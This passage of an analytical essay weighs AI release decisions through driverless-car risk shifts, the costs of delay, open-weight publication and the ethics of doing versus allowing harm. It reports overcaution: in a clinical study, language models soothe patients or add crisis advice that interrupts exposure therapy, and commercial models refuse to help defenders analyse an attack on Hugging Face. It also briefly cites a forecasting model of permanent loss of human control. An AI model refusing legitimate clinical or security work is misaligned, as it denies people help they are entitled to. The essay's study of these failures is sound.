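The result is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they judge well. Letting a model loosen the marking scheme may simply make the test easier. A model with only three billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the leading models, so the checklist task probably measures familiarity with moral ideas more than skill in weighing them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method does not test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. They also cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more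 than 30%. Nobody has given humans the original test, so it has no human baseline.

A model can learn the right considerations and still act on the wrong ones. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as therapists in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The patient retells a traumatic memory and stays with the distress until it becomes bearable. A therapist who soothes the patient too early reinforces the avoidance the treatment is meant to end.

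In one of the 250 scenarios, a patient is reliving a car crash, and the reference reply only asks how distressed the patient is. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 told the patient that they were safe and should take a slow breath, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite added advice to call a crisis line if they could not cope. In another scenario, Gemini told a patient who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. Gemini mistook a memory for an emergency there, which is an ordinary failure of understanding. The replies to the crash patient reflect a moral specification, to soothe people in distress, that suits most conversations but not exposure therapy.

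In the 175 scenarios that the researchers classed as close to a crisis, all four models scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's distress. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.90 for responding as a therapist should, while Gemini scored 0.62, Qwen 0.61 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 0.48. The paper puts more emphasis on the scenarios where patients were at imminent risk, in which three of the models' scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.33, but there were only six of these scenarios. It also reports Sonnet's score on them as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another.

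The experiment does not fully support the title's claim. No patients took part, so the clinical harm is inferred from how the therapy is supposed to work. The judges were other language models, and they often disagreed about what a therapist should do. The researchers blame safety training but did not compare the models with versions that lacked it.

In a second test, the researchers took exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a client to challenge unhelpful thoughts, and added statements such as that the client had had thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet often finished the exercise with a question about the client's safety, which the paper counts as interference. Many clinicians might think the question was right. If so, the disagreement is about what Sonnet should aim to do, and the training may have taught it one side's view quite well.

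### Two systems that each kill 40 people

A system can shift risk from one group to another even when its aim is clear and total deaths fall. In this invented example, human drivers kill 100 people a year on certain trips, 75 of them vehicle occupants and 25 pedestrians. A regulator is considering three systems for the same trips.

| | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
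| Human drivers | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| System A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| System B | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| System C | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Systems A and B each save 60 lives, so they are equally good if judged only by the total. But System A cuts both occupant and pedestrian deaths by 60%, while System B cuts occupant deaths by 93% and raises pedestrian deaths by 40%, or ten more each year than if people had kept driving.

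The German commission accepts programming that reduces the number of victims if the risk to every road user falls "in equal measure". System A meets this condition. Systems B and C do not, although C is safer than human drivers for both groups and has the fewest victims overall. Choosing A over C would mean 10 fewer victims among pedestrians but 20 more among occupants.

A weaker test would require only that no group be worse off than under human drivers. It would admit A and C but still reject B. This test suits release decisions better, because refusing C would leave both groups with human drivers, who are worse for everyone. The European expert group's report similarly calls for these vehicles to make all road users safer, including children, cyclists and older people.

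Defenders of System B can reasonably reply that occupants and pedestrians are mostly the same people at different times of day. Let *r* be how much a person rides in these vehicles and *w* how much they walk near them, each relative to the average. Their risk is proportional to 75*r* + 25*w* with human drivers and to 5*r* + 35*w* with System B. They are safer with System B if 70*r* > 10*w*, or *w* is less than seven times *r*. An average person, with both equal to 1, is much safer. Only someone who walks a lot and hardly ever rides is worse off. Some of the people in that position walk because they cannot afford to ride, and System B would increase their risk in order to make other people safer.

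The remedy depends on what caused the shift in risk. The makers of System B may have deliberately given passengers too much weight, in which case someone has to change their mind about whom to protect. Alternatively, its cameras may be poor at detecting people on foot. Koopman's team found that a widely used vision system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests for long stretches of video. Koopman also warned that wheelchair users appear too rarely in ordinary training data for a system to learn to recognise them reliably. Each missed person is an ordinary safety failure that better data could fix. But if the system mainly misses wheelchair users, it also shifts risk onto them, and a regulator who looked only at the average would not see this.

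### One choice applied everywhere

Software that drives many cars can make *correlated moral errors*, which are wrong choices that share one cause. Human drivers also make bad moral choices, but they do not all make the same one. Suppose that 1,000 similar situations arise in a year, that one response is right, and that each driver independently has a 70% chance of choosing it. About 300 choices will be wrong, and the number will nearly always be between 270 and 330. If one company's software handles all 1,000 situations instead, and its specification has a 70% chance of being right, the expected number of wrong choices is still 300, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

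The two cases are equal for a regulator who cares only about the expected number of wrong choices, but the difference matters for other reasons. A cyclist who meets an inconsiderate human driver today may meet a considerate one tomorrow, but when every car follows one specification, the people it disfavours lose every time. Correlation also raises the stakes of a mistake, since a regulator who releases the system may get all 1,000 wrong choices at once.

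Uniformity also has advantages. Awad and colleagues look forward to machines that, unlike people, "unerringly follow" a community's moral preferences, and a company can correct every car with one update. Human errors are also not fully independent, since drivers in the same country share habits and prejudices. The contrast in the example is therefore too sharp, although a fleet running on one piece of software is surely more uniform than human drivers are.

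Licensing several competing systems might restore some variety, but only if their faults differ. The closest evidence, from Suhas and colleagues, is discouraging. Qwen, Gemini and GPT-OSS-20B come from three different companies, but all three often interrupted exposure therapy to calm the patient. The judges flagged this fault in each model between 139 and 173 times in about 750 judgements. In the cognitive exercises, however, Qwen and Gemini almost never added safety messages, while Sonnet, which had done best at exposure therapy, added them in 31% of the cases that mentioned distress or self-harm. Models that share a fault in one task may not share it in another, so a regulator would have to test whether the systems' faults are correlated in the particular job they will do.

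### How much harm a moral fault can do

One argument is that a system's moral faults matter fairly little, because a moral specification can do harm only in cases where it decides the outcome. Lundgren similarly argues that the ethics of crashing concerns only accidents that involve a real choice, and that these are probably far fewer than the lives good safety requirements could save.

The argument is right about rare dilemmas. Suppose that a system has 40 fatal crashes a year where human drivers had 100, with one death in each, and that one crash in 100 is a true dilemma. The system would then face 0.4 dilemmas a year. Even if it killed five people every time it could have killed one, it would add only 1.6 deaths a year, against 60 lives saved. Its bad choices would cancel out the lives saved only if more than a third of its fatal crashes were such dilemmas. Withholding a much safer car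 until people agree about trolley problems is therefore very likely to be a withholding error.

The argument fails for risk shifts, because the specification sets the car's speed, lane position and distance from the kerb on every trip, not just in rare cases. If systems A and B differ only in their specifications, that difference accounts for 25 pedestrian deaths a year, even if none of the crashes looked like a dilemma. The ceiling is then too high to be reassuring. Counting lives does not help either, since both systems kill 40 people and the count shows no loss from choosing B over A. A badly captured aim can have equally widespread effects. If a model is meant to help with exposure sessions but calms patients whenever they are upset, it will do so in the middle of most sessions.

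Other wrongs do not appear in the death toll. A car that always hit the older of two pedestrians would kill as many people as one that chose at random, but the German rules would still prohibit it. A driverless taxi service that avoided poor neighbourhoods would have no crashes there, so a ceiling on the wrong based on crashes would be zero. The European expert group says these vehicles can cause injustice without a collision, for example through discrimination or the misuse of passengers' data. The German and EU rules ban distinctions between people outright, but such bans work only for wrongs that somebody has anticipated.

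## What waiting costs and what it can gain

If a regulator withholds a safer driverless car for a year to examine its moral faults, some people will die that year whom the car would have saved. Supporters of early release think this loss of life is so great that almost nothing the regulator could learn in the meantime would justify it.

### The argument from lives lost

The argument against waiting has four premises: the system is already safer than the people it would replace, people will use it, using it will make it safer still, and starting later delays both its use and its improvement. If all four are true, waiting leads to deaths that earlier use would have prevented.

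In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, written when Waymo had driven only 10 million miles, Templeton estimates how many deaths would result from delaying driverless cars. Templeton supposes that the cars start at 0.25% of their eventual use and double every year, reaching full use in nine or ten years. They would then replace a trillion miles of human driving a year. Over that distance, human drivers would kill 12,500 people, at one death per 80 million miles, and mature driverless cars would kill 2,000. Each year of delay would therefore lead to 10,500 more deaths, near the bottom of Templeton's range of 10,000 to 20,000 for the United States.

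A year's delay at the beginning loses as many lives as the cars would save in a year at full use, even though there are hardly any cars at first. Let *s*₁ be the number of lives saved in the first year after release, *s*₂ the number in the second, and so on. Over *T* years, immediate release saves *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₜ lives. Release a year later saves the same series without its last term. The delay therefore loses *s*ₜ lives, the number saved in the last year, when the cars save the most. In the invented example, the system takes over all its trips at once and saves 60 lives every year, so a year's delay loses 60.

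The same arithmetic makes the death toll from early crashes look small. A car 80 times as deadly as a human driver would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles, far fewer than 10,500. Templeton does not recommend such a car, because people care about who causes a death as well as how many people die. But Templeton concludes that anyone who asks for caution has to justify it, just as anyone who asks to take a risk does.

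### RAND's model of early and late release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND had already made a more careful version of the argument. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves 2017) describes a model that estimates the deaths each year with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions, including how fast driving would grow without driverless cars, how the safety of ordinary cars would change, and when and how widely driverless cars would spread. The user also chooses how safe driverless cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, and how much extra travel they cause.

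The researchers used it to compare three rules across about 500 scenarios. The rules let people buy the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), the 10% rule could prevent thousands more deaths than the stricter rules over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the full report, which found that the 10% rule saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In many cases the long-term difference was more than half a million lives. At best, waiting roughly tied with the 10% rule in the long term, and only if the cars improved quickly without wide use.

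RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) includes two scenarios for introducing self-driving cars in the United States. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of the country's driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect, and sales begin in 2040. People adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

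Most of that gap comes from earlier adoption rather than faster learning. Early release puts the cars on the road 20 years sooner but makes them nearly perfect only five years sooner. If their share of driving rises in a straight line to 80% and then stays there, by 2070 the early cars will have done the equivalent of 24 years of all the country's driving, and the late ones 12. That two-to-one ratio is about the same as the ratio of lives saved, even though the calculation leaves out faster learning.

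Earlier deployment came out ahead in every long-term comparison, but the scenarios are combinations of assumptions that the researchers chose, not a sample of likely futures. Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. In *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017), Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", partly because there was no agreed way to compare the cars with human drivers. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the report.

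Kalra's own conclusion was milder than the model's results, because the model did not account for public backlash and Kalra feared that one bad crash could halt the industry. Kalra concluded that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

### How far the question has moved

Driverless cars arrived later than in RAND's first scenario, and as taxis. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its service to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes falls between RAND's two stricter thresholds, so the debate about whether to accept a car that is only 10% safer is out of date in those cities.

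The comparison is indirect, though. RAND's results concerned deaths and assumed cars sold to consumers, who would drive them wherever they liked. Waymo's record comes from the limited areas it serves. If Waymo asks to operate in snow or on country roads, its cars might be only slightly safer at first than the people who drive there now, and a regulator would face RAND's question again.

Waymo's record also bears on the researchers' assumptions about learning. Groves told Mozes that nearly perfect cars might be extremely hard to achieve without widespread deployment. Waymo reached its 82% after 271 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. That is a very small release by RAND's standards, but the cars drove on public roads with nobody at the wheel.

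### Where the premises are weak

A car seems to need some public driving, but not mass adoption, to become much safer than people. Engineers can test it against known hazards on tracks and in simulators. They also learn from driving it on public roads with a safety driver, who Templeton thinks speeds up development by recording the car's mistakes. This weakens the claim that every restriction on the number of cars slows their improvement, though it does not support keeping them off the road altogether.

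Some critics deny that future benefits can justify exposing the public to risk at all. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes one who points out that a drug company cannot escape the rules on cancer trials by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. The comparison fits a car with no safety record, and in one respect it understates the problem, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, never agreed to take part. The comparison is weaker for a car that has already shown a large benefit on the same kind of street.

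A scandal could also delay AI systems by more time than early release gains. Uber had to stop all its testing after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Groves warned in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* (Said, 2017) that a public unprepared for such deaths might put the whole technology "on ice for 20 years". By Templeton's reckoning, releasing a year early gains one year of savings at full use. If early release also adds a probability *b* of a 20-year freeze, the expected loss is 20*b* such years, so early release is worthwhile only if *b* is below 5%.

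So far, however, scandals have stopped individual companies but not the technology. Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its driverless miles since the crash that led to Cruise losing its permit. Templeton adds that several deaths in Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, did not noticeably slow sales. Nobody can predict the reaction to a crash that kills a child, but a 20-year freeze is the extreme case.

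Road deaths may also fall without driverless cars. Said notes that automatic braking and lane-keeping sensors already make human-driven cars safer, and *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, 2018) treats automated vehicles as one of several ways to end road deaths. If such measures cut the 100 annual deaths in the invented example to 70, while the system still killed 40, each year of delay would lead to 30 avoidable deaths instead of 60. This is not a reason to prefer delay, because a regulator can require automatic braking and license driverless cars in the same year.

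Templeton's assumption that a late start delays everything equally is also open to doubt. If people adopt a proven car faster than an unproven one, as in RAND's second scenario, they make up some of the lost time. The regulator also may not be what limits the number of cars on the road. If a company can build only 1,000 cars this year, a permit for 10,000 saves no more lives than a permit for 1,000. Estimates of the lives lost to slow adoption include delays from every cause, but a regulator is responsible only for the delay it causes.

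These objections lower the estimated harm from delay, but not to zero. Each year of unnecessary restriction on a system with a record like Waymo's probably leads to deaths. Waiting is therefore justified only if it brings some benefit.

### When waiting gains something

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the main possible gain from waiting, using the example of whether to develop a natural area. A developer who waits can still build next year, but one who builds cannot restore the wilderness if it later proves more valuable than anyone thought. If better information is on its way, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*, even for someone who does not mind risk.

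Waiting has option value only under demanding conditions. Information that could change the decision must arrive during the delay, and release must be harder to undo than to postpone. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, adds that a company that only waits learns nothing about using the system. Its model includes a third choice, a limited pilot, which costs something but lets the company learn while remaining free to decide later.

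Deaths during the delay are also irreversible, but they do not prevent the regulator from releasing the system next year, so they count as a harm of waiting, not as a loss of future choices. Where waiting does close off choices, the argument can favour acting now. Climate policy is the standard example, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) has the reader work out when each policy is better. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, and acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon.

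### A year's wait in the invented example

The hypothetical system would save 60 lives a year for ten years, and the probability *q* that its moral specification is seriously wrong is 0.1. Suppose its makers could study the specification for a year before release, with an even chance of fixing any serious fault. They could not tell whether they had succeeded, so the regulator would release the system either way. Waiting would mean 60 fewer lives saved, but it would halve the risk of the moral loss *L*, from 0.1 to 0.05. For simplicity, assume *L* is the same over nine years of use as over ten.

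If *L* is 3,000, releasing now is worth 300 lives and waiting is worth 390. But the makers may be able to correct a fault after release. If updates would cut *L* to 300, releasing now is worth 570 lives and waiting is worth 525. The last row of the table is for the case where the study also shows whether the fault is still there, so that the regulator can refuse a faulty system.

| | *L* = 3,000 | *L* = 300 |
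|---|---|---|
| Release now | 600 − 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 | 600 − 0.1 × 300 = 570 |
| Wait a year, then release | 540 − 0.05 × 3,000 = 390 | 540 − 0.05 × 300 = 525 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the fault remains, then decide | 0.95 × 540 = 513 | 525 |

Knowing whether the fault remains is worth 123 lives when *L* is 3,000, because the regulator would then withhold a faulty system that would have done great harm. It is worth nothing when *L* is 300, because even a faulty system would save a net 240 lives and the regulator would release it anyway.

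If the regulator will release the system in any case, a simple rule covers the comparison. Let *s* be the probability that a year's study fixes a fault that is there. Waiting is better when

*s* × *q* × *L* > 60.

With *q* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.5, *L* has to be more than 1,200. With *L* at 3,000, *s* has to be more than 0.2.

A pilot can do better than either choice. Suppose the regulator allows the system on a tenth of the trips during the year of study, which saves 6 lives. If a faulty specification does 300 lives' worth of wrong a year at full scale, the pilot's expected moral loss is 3 lives. Suppose also that watching the system in use raises the makers' chance of fixing a fault from 0.5 to 0.7. With *L* at 3,000, the total is 6 − 3 + 540 − 90 = 453, compared with 390 for waiting without a pilot. Of the 63 extra lives, 60 come from the makers' better chance of fixing a fault and 3 from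 the pilot's trips.

The pilot is worth this much only if the makers learn from it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, make that a condition of release. They propose that a company could deploy its cars with less certainty about safety than traditional methods require, provided it has sound engineering and a strong safety culture and measures more strictly how the cars perform in use.

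### Whether waiting settles a moral dispute

The value of *s* depends heavily on the kind of moral fault. It can be high when the fault is a badly captured aim. Researchers tested language models on exposure therapy using 250 written scenarios and no real patients, and found that the models calmed the fictional patients at the wrong moment. A maker could repeat that test, retrain the model and test it again within a year.

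Waiting for more laboratory work helps less when a system shifts risk from one group of people to another, and a pilot deployment is more useful than a pause. A maker can calculate how close its cars will pass to cyclists, but it can learn how many cyclists they injure only from crash data on cars in service.

When people simply disagree about what a car should do, *s* may be close to zero, because more surveys would measure the disagreement without settling it. If *s* is zero, waiting a year loses 60 lives and gains nothing, no matter how large *L* is. So Templeton is right to object that slowing development until someone answers the trolley problem would lead to many deaths.

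A delay can lead to a decision even when it can't resolve a disagreement. Germany's ethics commission issued its rules by the year after it was appointed, although its members still disagreed about the hardest cases. If a specification is incomplete because nobody with authority has chosen a rule, a short wait can therefore help, provided that a specific body has to choose one by a set date.

Releasing a system can also help people form a view on a disputed choice. Few people in San Francisco could have had a firm opinion about assertive driverless cars before crossing the road in front of one. But the company's choice may become normal in the meantime. An update can make the cars less assertive overnight, but the company may object, as may passengers who have become used to quicker trips. A moral choice can therefore be hard to reverse politically even when the technical change is easy,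 so a regulator who relies on later updates should set *L* higher than the technology alone would suggest.

### When a release cannot be undone

In the example, early release became the better choice when updates reduced *L* to 300. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can update or withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Publishing the weights would return *L* to 3,000 in the example, making waiting the better choice again. *Real Option AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its model of companies' behaviour, where the most profitable pattern is long quiet periods and bursts of reversible patches, with harder-to-reverse changes coming less often.

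Withholding a model does less good if people can get an equivalent elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies this for models that can help both attackers and defenders, as in computer security. The paper assumes that while a company withholds its model, each group obtains a substitute at a constant rate *λ*. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), and releasing the model adds to a group's abilities only if it has no substitute.

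The paper's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. After a year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps the defenders more. If the rates are instead 0.2 for the attackers and 1.5 for the defenders, 82% of the attackers and 22% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, and publishing helps the attackers almost four times as much as the defenders. Publishing also helps casual attackers, who could rarely have found a substitute.

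An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hold back defenders. An autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model with published weights that they ran themselves. Commey notes that the case does not show how often such refusals happen, or that published weights would have prevented the attack.

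The paper compares four policies for the company: keeping control of the model, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Continued control was best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and in 7.7% with narrower ones.

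The formula for the head start is more useful than the ranking. If defenders put protection in place at a rate *μ* and attackers find a substitute at a rate *λ*, the defenders' chance of finishing first is at most *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*), however long the head start lasts. At the baseline rates of 2.5 for *μ* and 0.95 for *λ*, that limit is 72%. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, with rates of 0.5 and 4, the limit is 11%, and delaying publication is nearly useless as protection.

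In practice, companies may not be able to wait long. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the best models with published weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025.

### When a rival will not wait

A rival can also make waiting worse than releasing now. In the invented example with *L* at 3,000, suppose a less careful company has a system that saves as many lives but has twice the chance of a serious moral fault. If that company takes over the trips, the outcome is worth 600 − 0.2 × 3,000, or zero. Let *r* be the probability that it does so while the first company waits. Waiting is then worth 390(1 − *r*), which is less than the 300 from releasing now once *r* is above 23%. A regulator who can hold back both companies avoids this problem, but it remains for a regulator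 who can restrict only the careful company and for a country whose rivals are abroad.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats the rival as a limit on how long the leader can pause development of ever stronger AI. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

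In the model, a month's pause lowers the total danger if

*mA* > *w*.

Here *m* is the fraction of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger from the existing system while everyone waits. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.386. At the start, *mA* is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, which is far more than the 0.002 for *w*, so a pause is well worthwhile. By month 16 it no longer is, because the existing system has become dangerous and less danger remains for new research to reduce.

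The product *mA* corresponds to *sqL* in the invented example. If research removes no danger, *m* is zero, and in the basic version of the model a pause only prolongs exposure to the existing system. In a fuller version, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company passes through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. An early pause can then reduce risk even if nobody learns anything. This result assumes that faster progress does not make each step more dangerous.

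Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk under a cap and never to fall more than a year behind. The cap is 4.9% for the three leading companies together. At the assumed productivity, making the final system safe enough would take at least 17 months, even if all computing power went to safety research. The schedule allows 30 months for both developing the system and making it safe enough. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

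These figures come from one group's judgements, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%. Lowering the estimate and the cap by the same proportion would leave the 57% unchanged. The result depends much more on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

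## Whether deaths from withholding count as much as deaths from release

The calculations so far have counted a death during a delay the same as a death that a released system causes. Many people disagree. They would blame a regulator more if a newly licensed car killed a pedestrian than if a drunk driver killed one while the regulator was considering the licence. If they are right, a safer system has to save more lives to justify its release than a simple count requires.

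Let *k* be the number of deaths under human drivers that count as much as one death under the system. If all deaths count equally, *k* is 1. In the invented example, human drivers kill 100 people a year and the system would kill 40, so release is better if 40*k* < 100, or *k* < 2.5. If deaths fell by 82%, as injury crashes did with Waymo, the limit would be 5.6. For a car only 10% safer than human drivers, it would be 1.11. The dispute about *k* therefore matters most for systems that are only slightly safer than people.

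### The parity argument

The argument for setting *k* at 1 is the *parity argument*. It has four premises:

1. Regulators who keep back a safer system can foresee that people will die whom it would have spared.
2. They could prevent those deaths by allowing the system.
3. Every life counts equally, whether a person or a machine ends it.
4. Regulators are as responsible for deaths they foresee and could prevent as for deaths that follow from a system they allow.

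It follows that a release error and a withholding error are equally bad if they lead to the same number of avoidable deaths.

The first two premises are factual claims, and they are probably true of Waymo on the kinds of street where its cars have driven, except for deaths that a permit would not prevent. Hardly anyone rejects the third premise, but opponents reject the fourth, usually because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it.

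### Doing harm and allowing it

Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who fails to throw a drowning swimmer a rope allows it. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* gives the example of a driver who can reach five drowning people in time to rescue them only by running over someone lying in the road with a broken leg. Most people think the driver must not do it, although five will then die instead of one. For a driver who would do the killing, *k* is therefore more than 5. If the same were true of a regulator, the system in the invented example would fail the test, and Waymo's cars would pass only narrowly, if at all.

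Some philosophers deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks that Jones is no better than Smith.

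Warren Quinn answers that the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how much justification an act needs, not how bad an unjustified act is. Smith and Jones both have no justification, so they can be equally bad even if doing harm normally needs a stronger reason than allowing it. Quinn's version is the relevant one here because a regulator who licenses a safer car has a justification, the lives it will save, and the question is whether that is enough.

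The distinction between doing and allowing harm also differs from the one between acting and doing nothing. The encyclopedia's examples include an actor who ruins a performance by staying at home, and a donor who lets a child starve by phoning to cancel a payment. Signing a licence is an act, but that does not settle whether the regulator does harm or allows it.

### Whether governments can merely allow a death

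Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them matters little for governments, even if it matters for individuals. They assume, based on studies available at the time, that each execution deters about 18 murders. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, calls those studies highly suspect, but the argument about governments does not depend on them.

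Sunstein and Vermeule's argument has two parts. The first is that a government cannot avoid acting, because some policy will always be in force. They imagine officials choosing between two packages of measures against murder, identical except that one includes the death penalty. The two choices are equally deliberate, they argue, so if leaving out the death penalty leads to more murders, officials cannot call those deaths a mere omission. They say the same of officials who refuse to adopt road or drug safety rules that would save lives.

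They then consider why individuals might be entitled to treat doing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. Doing harm usually shows a worse character, and a general duty to help would take away much of everyone's freedom. Officials cannot claim that freedom, because citizens do not infringe an official's liberty by asking for protection from violence. An official's character also does not determine which policy is better.

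*Doing, Allowing, and the State* accepts that governments always act, but argues that what matters is whether the state itself harms someone, not how active it is. A driver who stops for one injured person, when a different choice would have saved five others, has made a choice but has not killed the five. Similarly, a murderer is responsible for a murder in a way that the government is not. The state does have a special duty to protect its citizens, but this also gives it a special reason not to harm them. A bodyguard has more reason than a stranger both to stop someone punching the client and not to punch the client.

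*Killing in Good Conscience* objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify any state injustice that promised to prevent more injustice of the same kind. Other writers partly support Sunstein and Vermeule. *Intending, foreseeing, and the state* argues that the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it does not matter morally in itself when the state acts. Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, argues that neither this difference nor the one between causing and allowing harm is enough to absolve the state of deaths that result from its policies.

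The critics have a good case about executions, because an executioner kills a particular person on purpose, which Steiker considers a distinctive wrong. But licensing a car is not much like an execution, because the state only permits a dangerous activity and someone else does the harm. That is true whether or not the regulator allows the system. The company's cars will kill some people if it does, and human drivers, whom the state also licenses, will kill more if it doesn't. The critics' distinction therefore gives the regulator no reason to set *k* above 1.

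A ban may even be the more active choice. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* considers someone who ties your hands while an attacker breaks your legs, and who therefore seems to share the blame. States similarly limit what people may do in their own defence, but the paper argues that this wrongs nobody because the limits make each person safer. A regulator who stops people from riding in a safer car cannot use that argument unless the ban protects someone else.

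The distinction between killing and letting die still applies to the company, because its cars cause the deaths, and it would apply to a city that ran its own driverless buses. Either might have a reason for caution that a regulator lacks.

### Victims who would otherwise have lived

A system that halves road deaths also changes who is on which street at which moment, so some people die who would have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. In it, human drivers kill 32,000 people a year, and driverless cars cut that to 16,000 by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others. Lin finds this kind of trade troubling.

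Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin take the objection seriously, because they think a liberal state may not violate one person's basic rights for the benefit of others, however many benefit. They argue that driverless cars need not violate anyone's basic rights, because what matters is each person's risk when the decision is made, not what happens to them afterwards. A traveller who chooses a plane because it is safer than a boat has chosen rationally even if the plane crashes. A modern glued-in windscreen may delay a rescue and lead to someone's death, but it was still in that person's interest to have one.

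The change in Lin's example can be judged either before or after the deaths occur. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over 320 million people. The change cuts each person's chance of dying on the road from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000, with a 1 in 16,000 chance of saving a given person and a 1 in 80,000 chance of killing them. Everyone therefore has reason to want it beforehand, even though 4,000 people will afterward have lost their lives because of it.

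But judging by outcomes does not clearly favour a ban. The 20,000 people who would have died without release have the same complaint against withholding as the 4,000 have against release, if the 4,000 have one at all. Nobody can identify the 20,000, but most of the 4,000 are also unidentifiable, because investigators can rarely tell whether someone who died in a crash with a driverless car would otherwise have lived. The objection supports a ban only if the state does harm by granting a licence but merely allows harm by refusing one.

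Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make one exception, for cars that raise the risk to an identifiable group. They say this could be a major ethical problem, because the group's members cannot regard the change as being in their interest. The exception is right, but whether it applies depends on how finely a regulator divides the population, since pedestrians as a whole may be safer while wheelchair users are in more danger.

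### Risks that nobody agreed to

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but the pedestrians around it have no say. The libertarian philosopher Jessica Flanigan uses consent to argue against withholding drugs. Anomaly's review of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* describes its case that patients should have far more control over the risks they take with medicines. *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017), an advocate's essay in Cato Unbound, quotes her point that people can consent to a dangerous drug but "cannot consent to policies" under which they die waiting for a useful one.

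Flanigan's point is stronger for medicines than for cars, because a patient who takes a drug mostly risks their own health, while a driverless car also puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. But pedestrians did not consent to the risk from human drivers either. If driverless cars lower the risk to every pedestrian, objecting to them for lack of consent means defending a larger risk that nobody agreed to over a smaller one. The lack of consent is a good reason to hold a public hearing before licensing the cars, but not to give less weight to the deaths human drivers cause.

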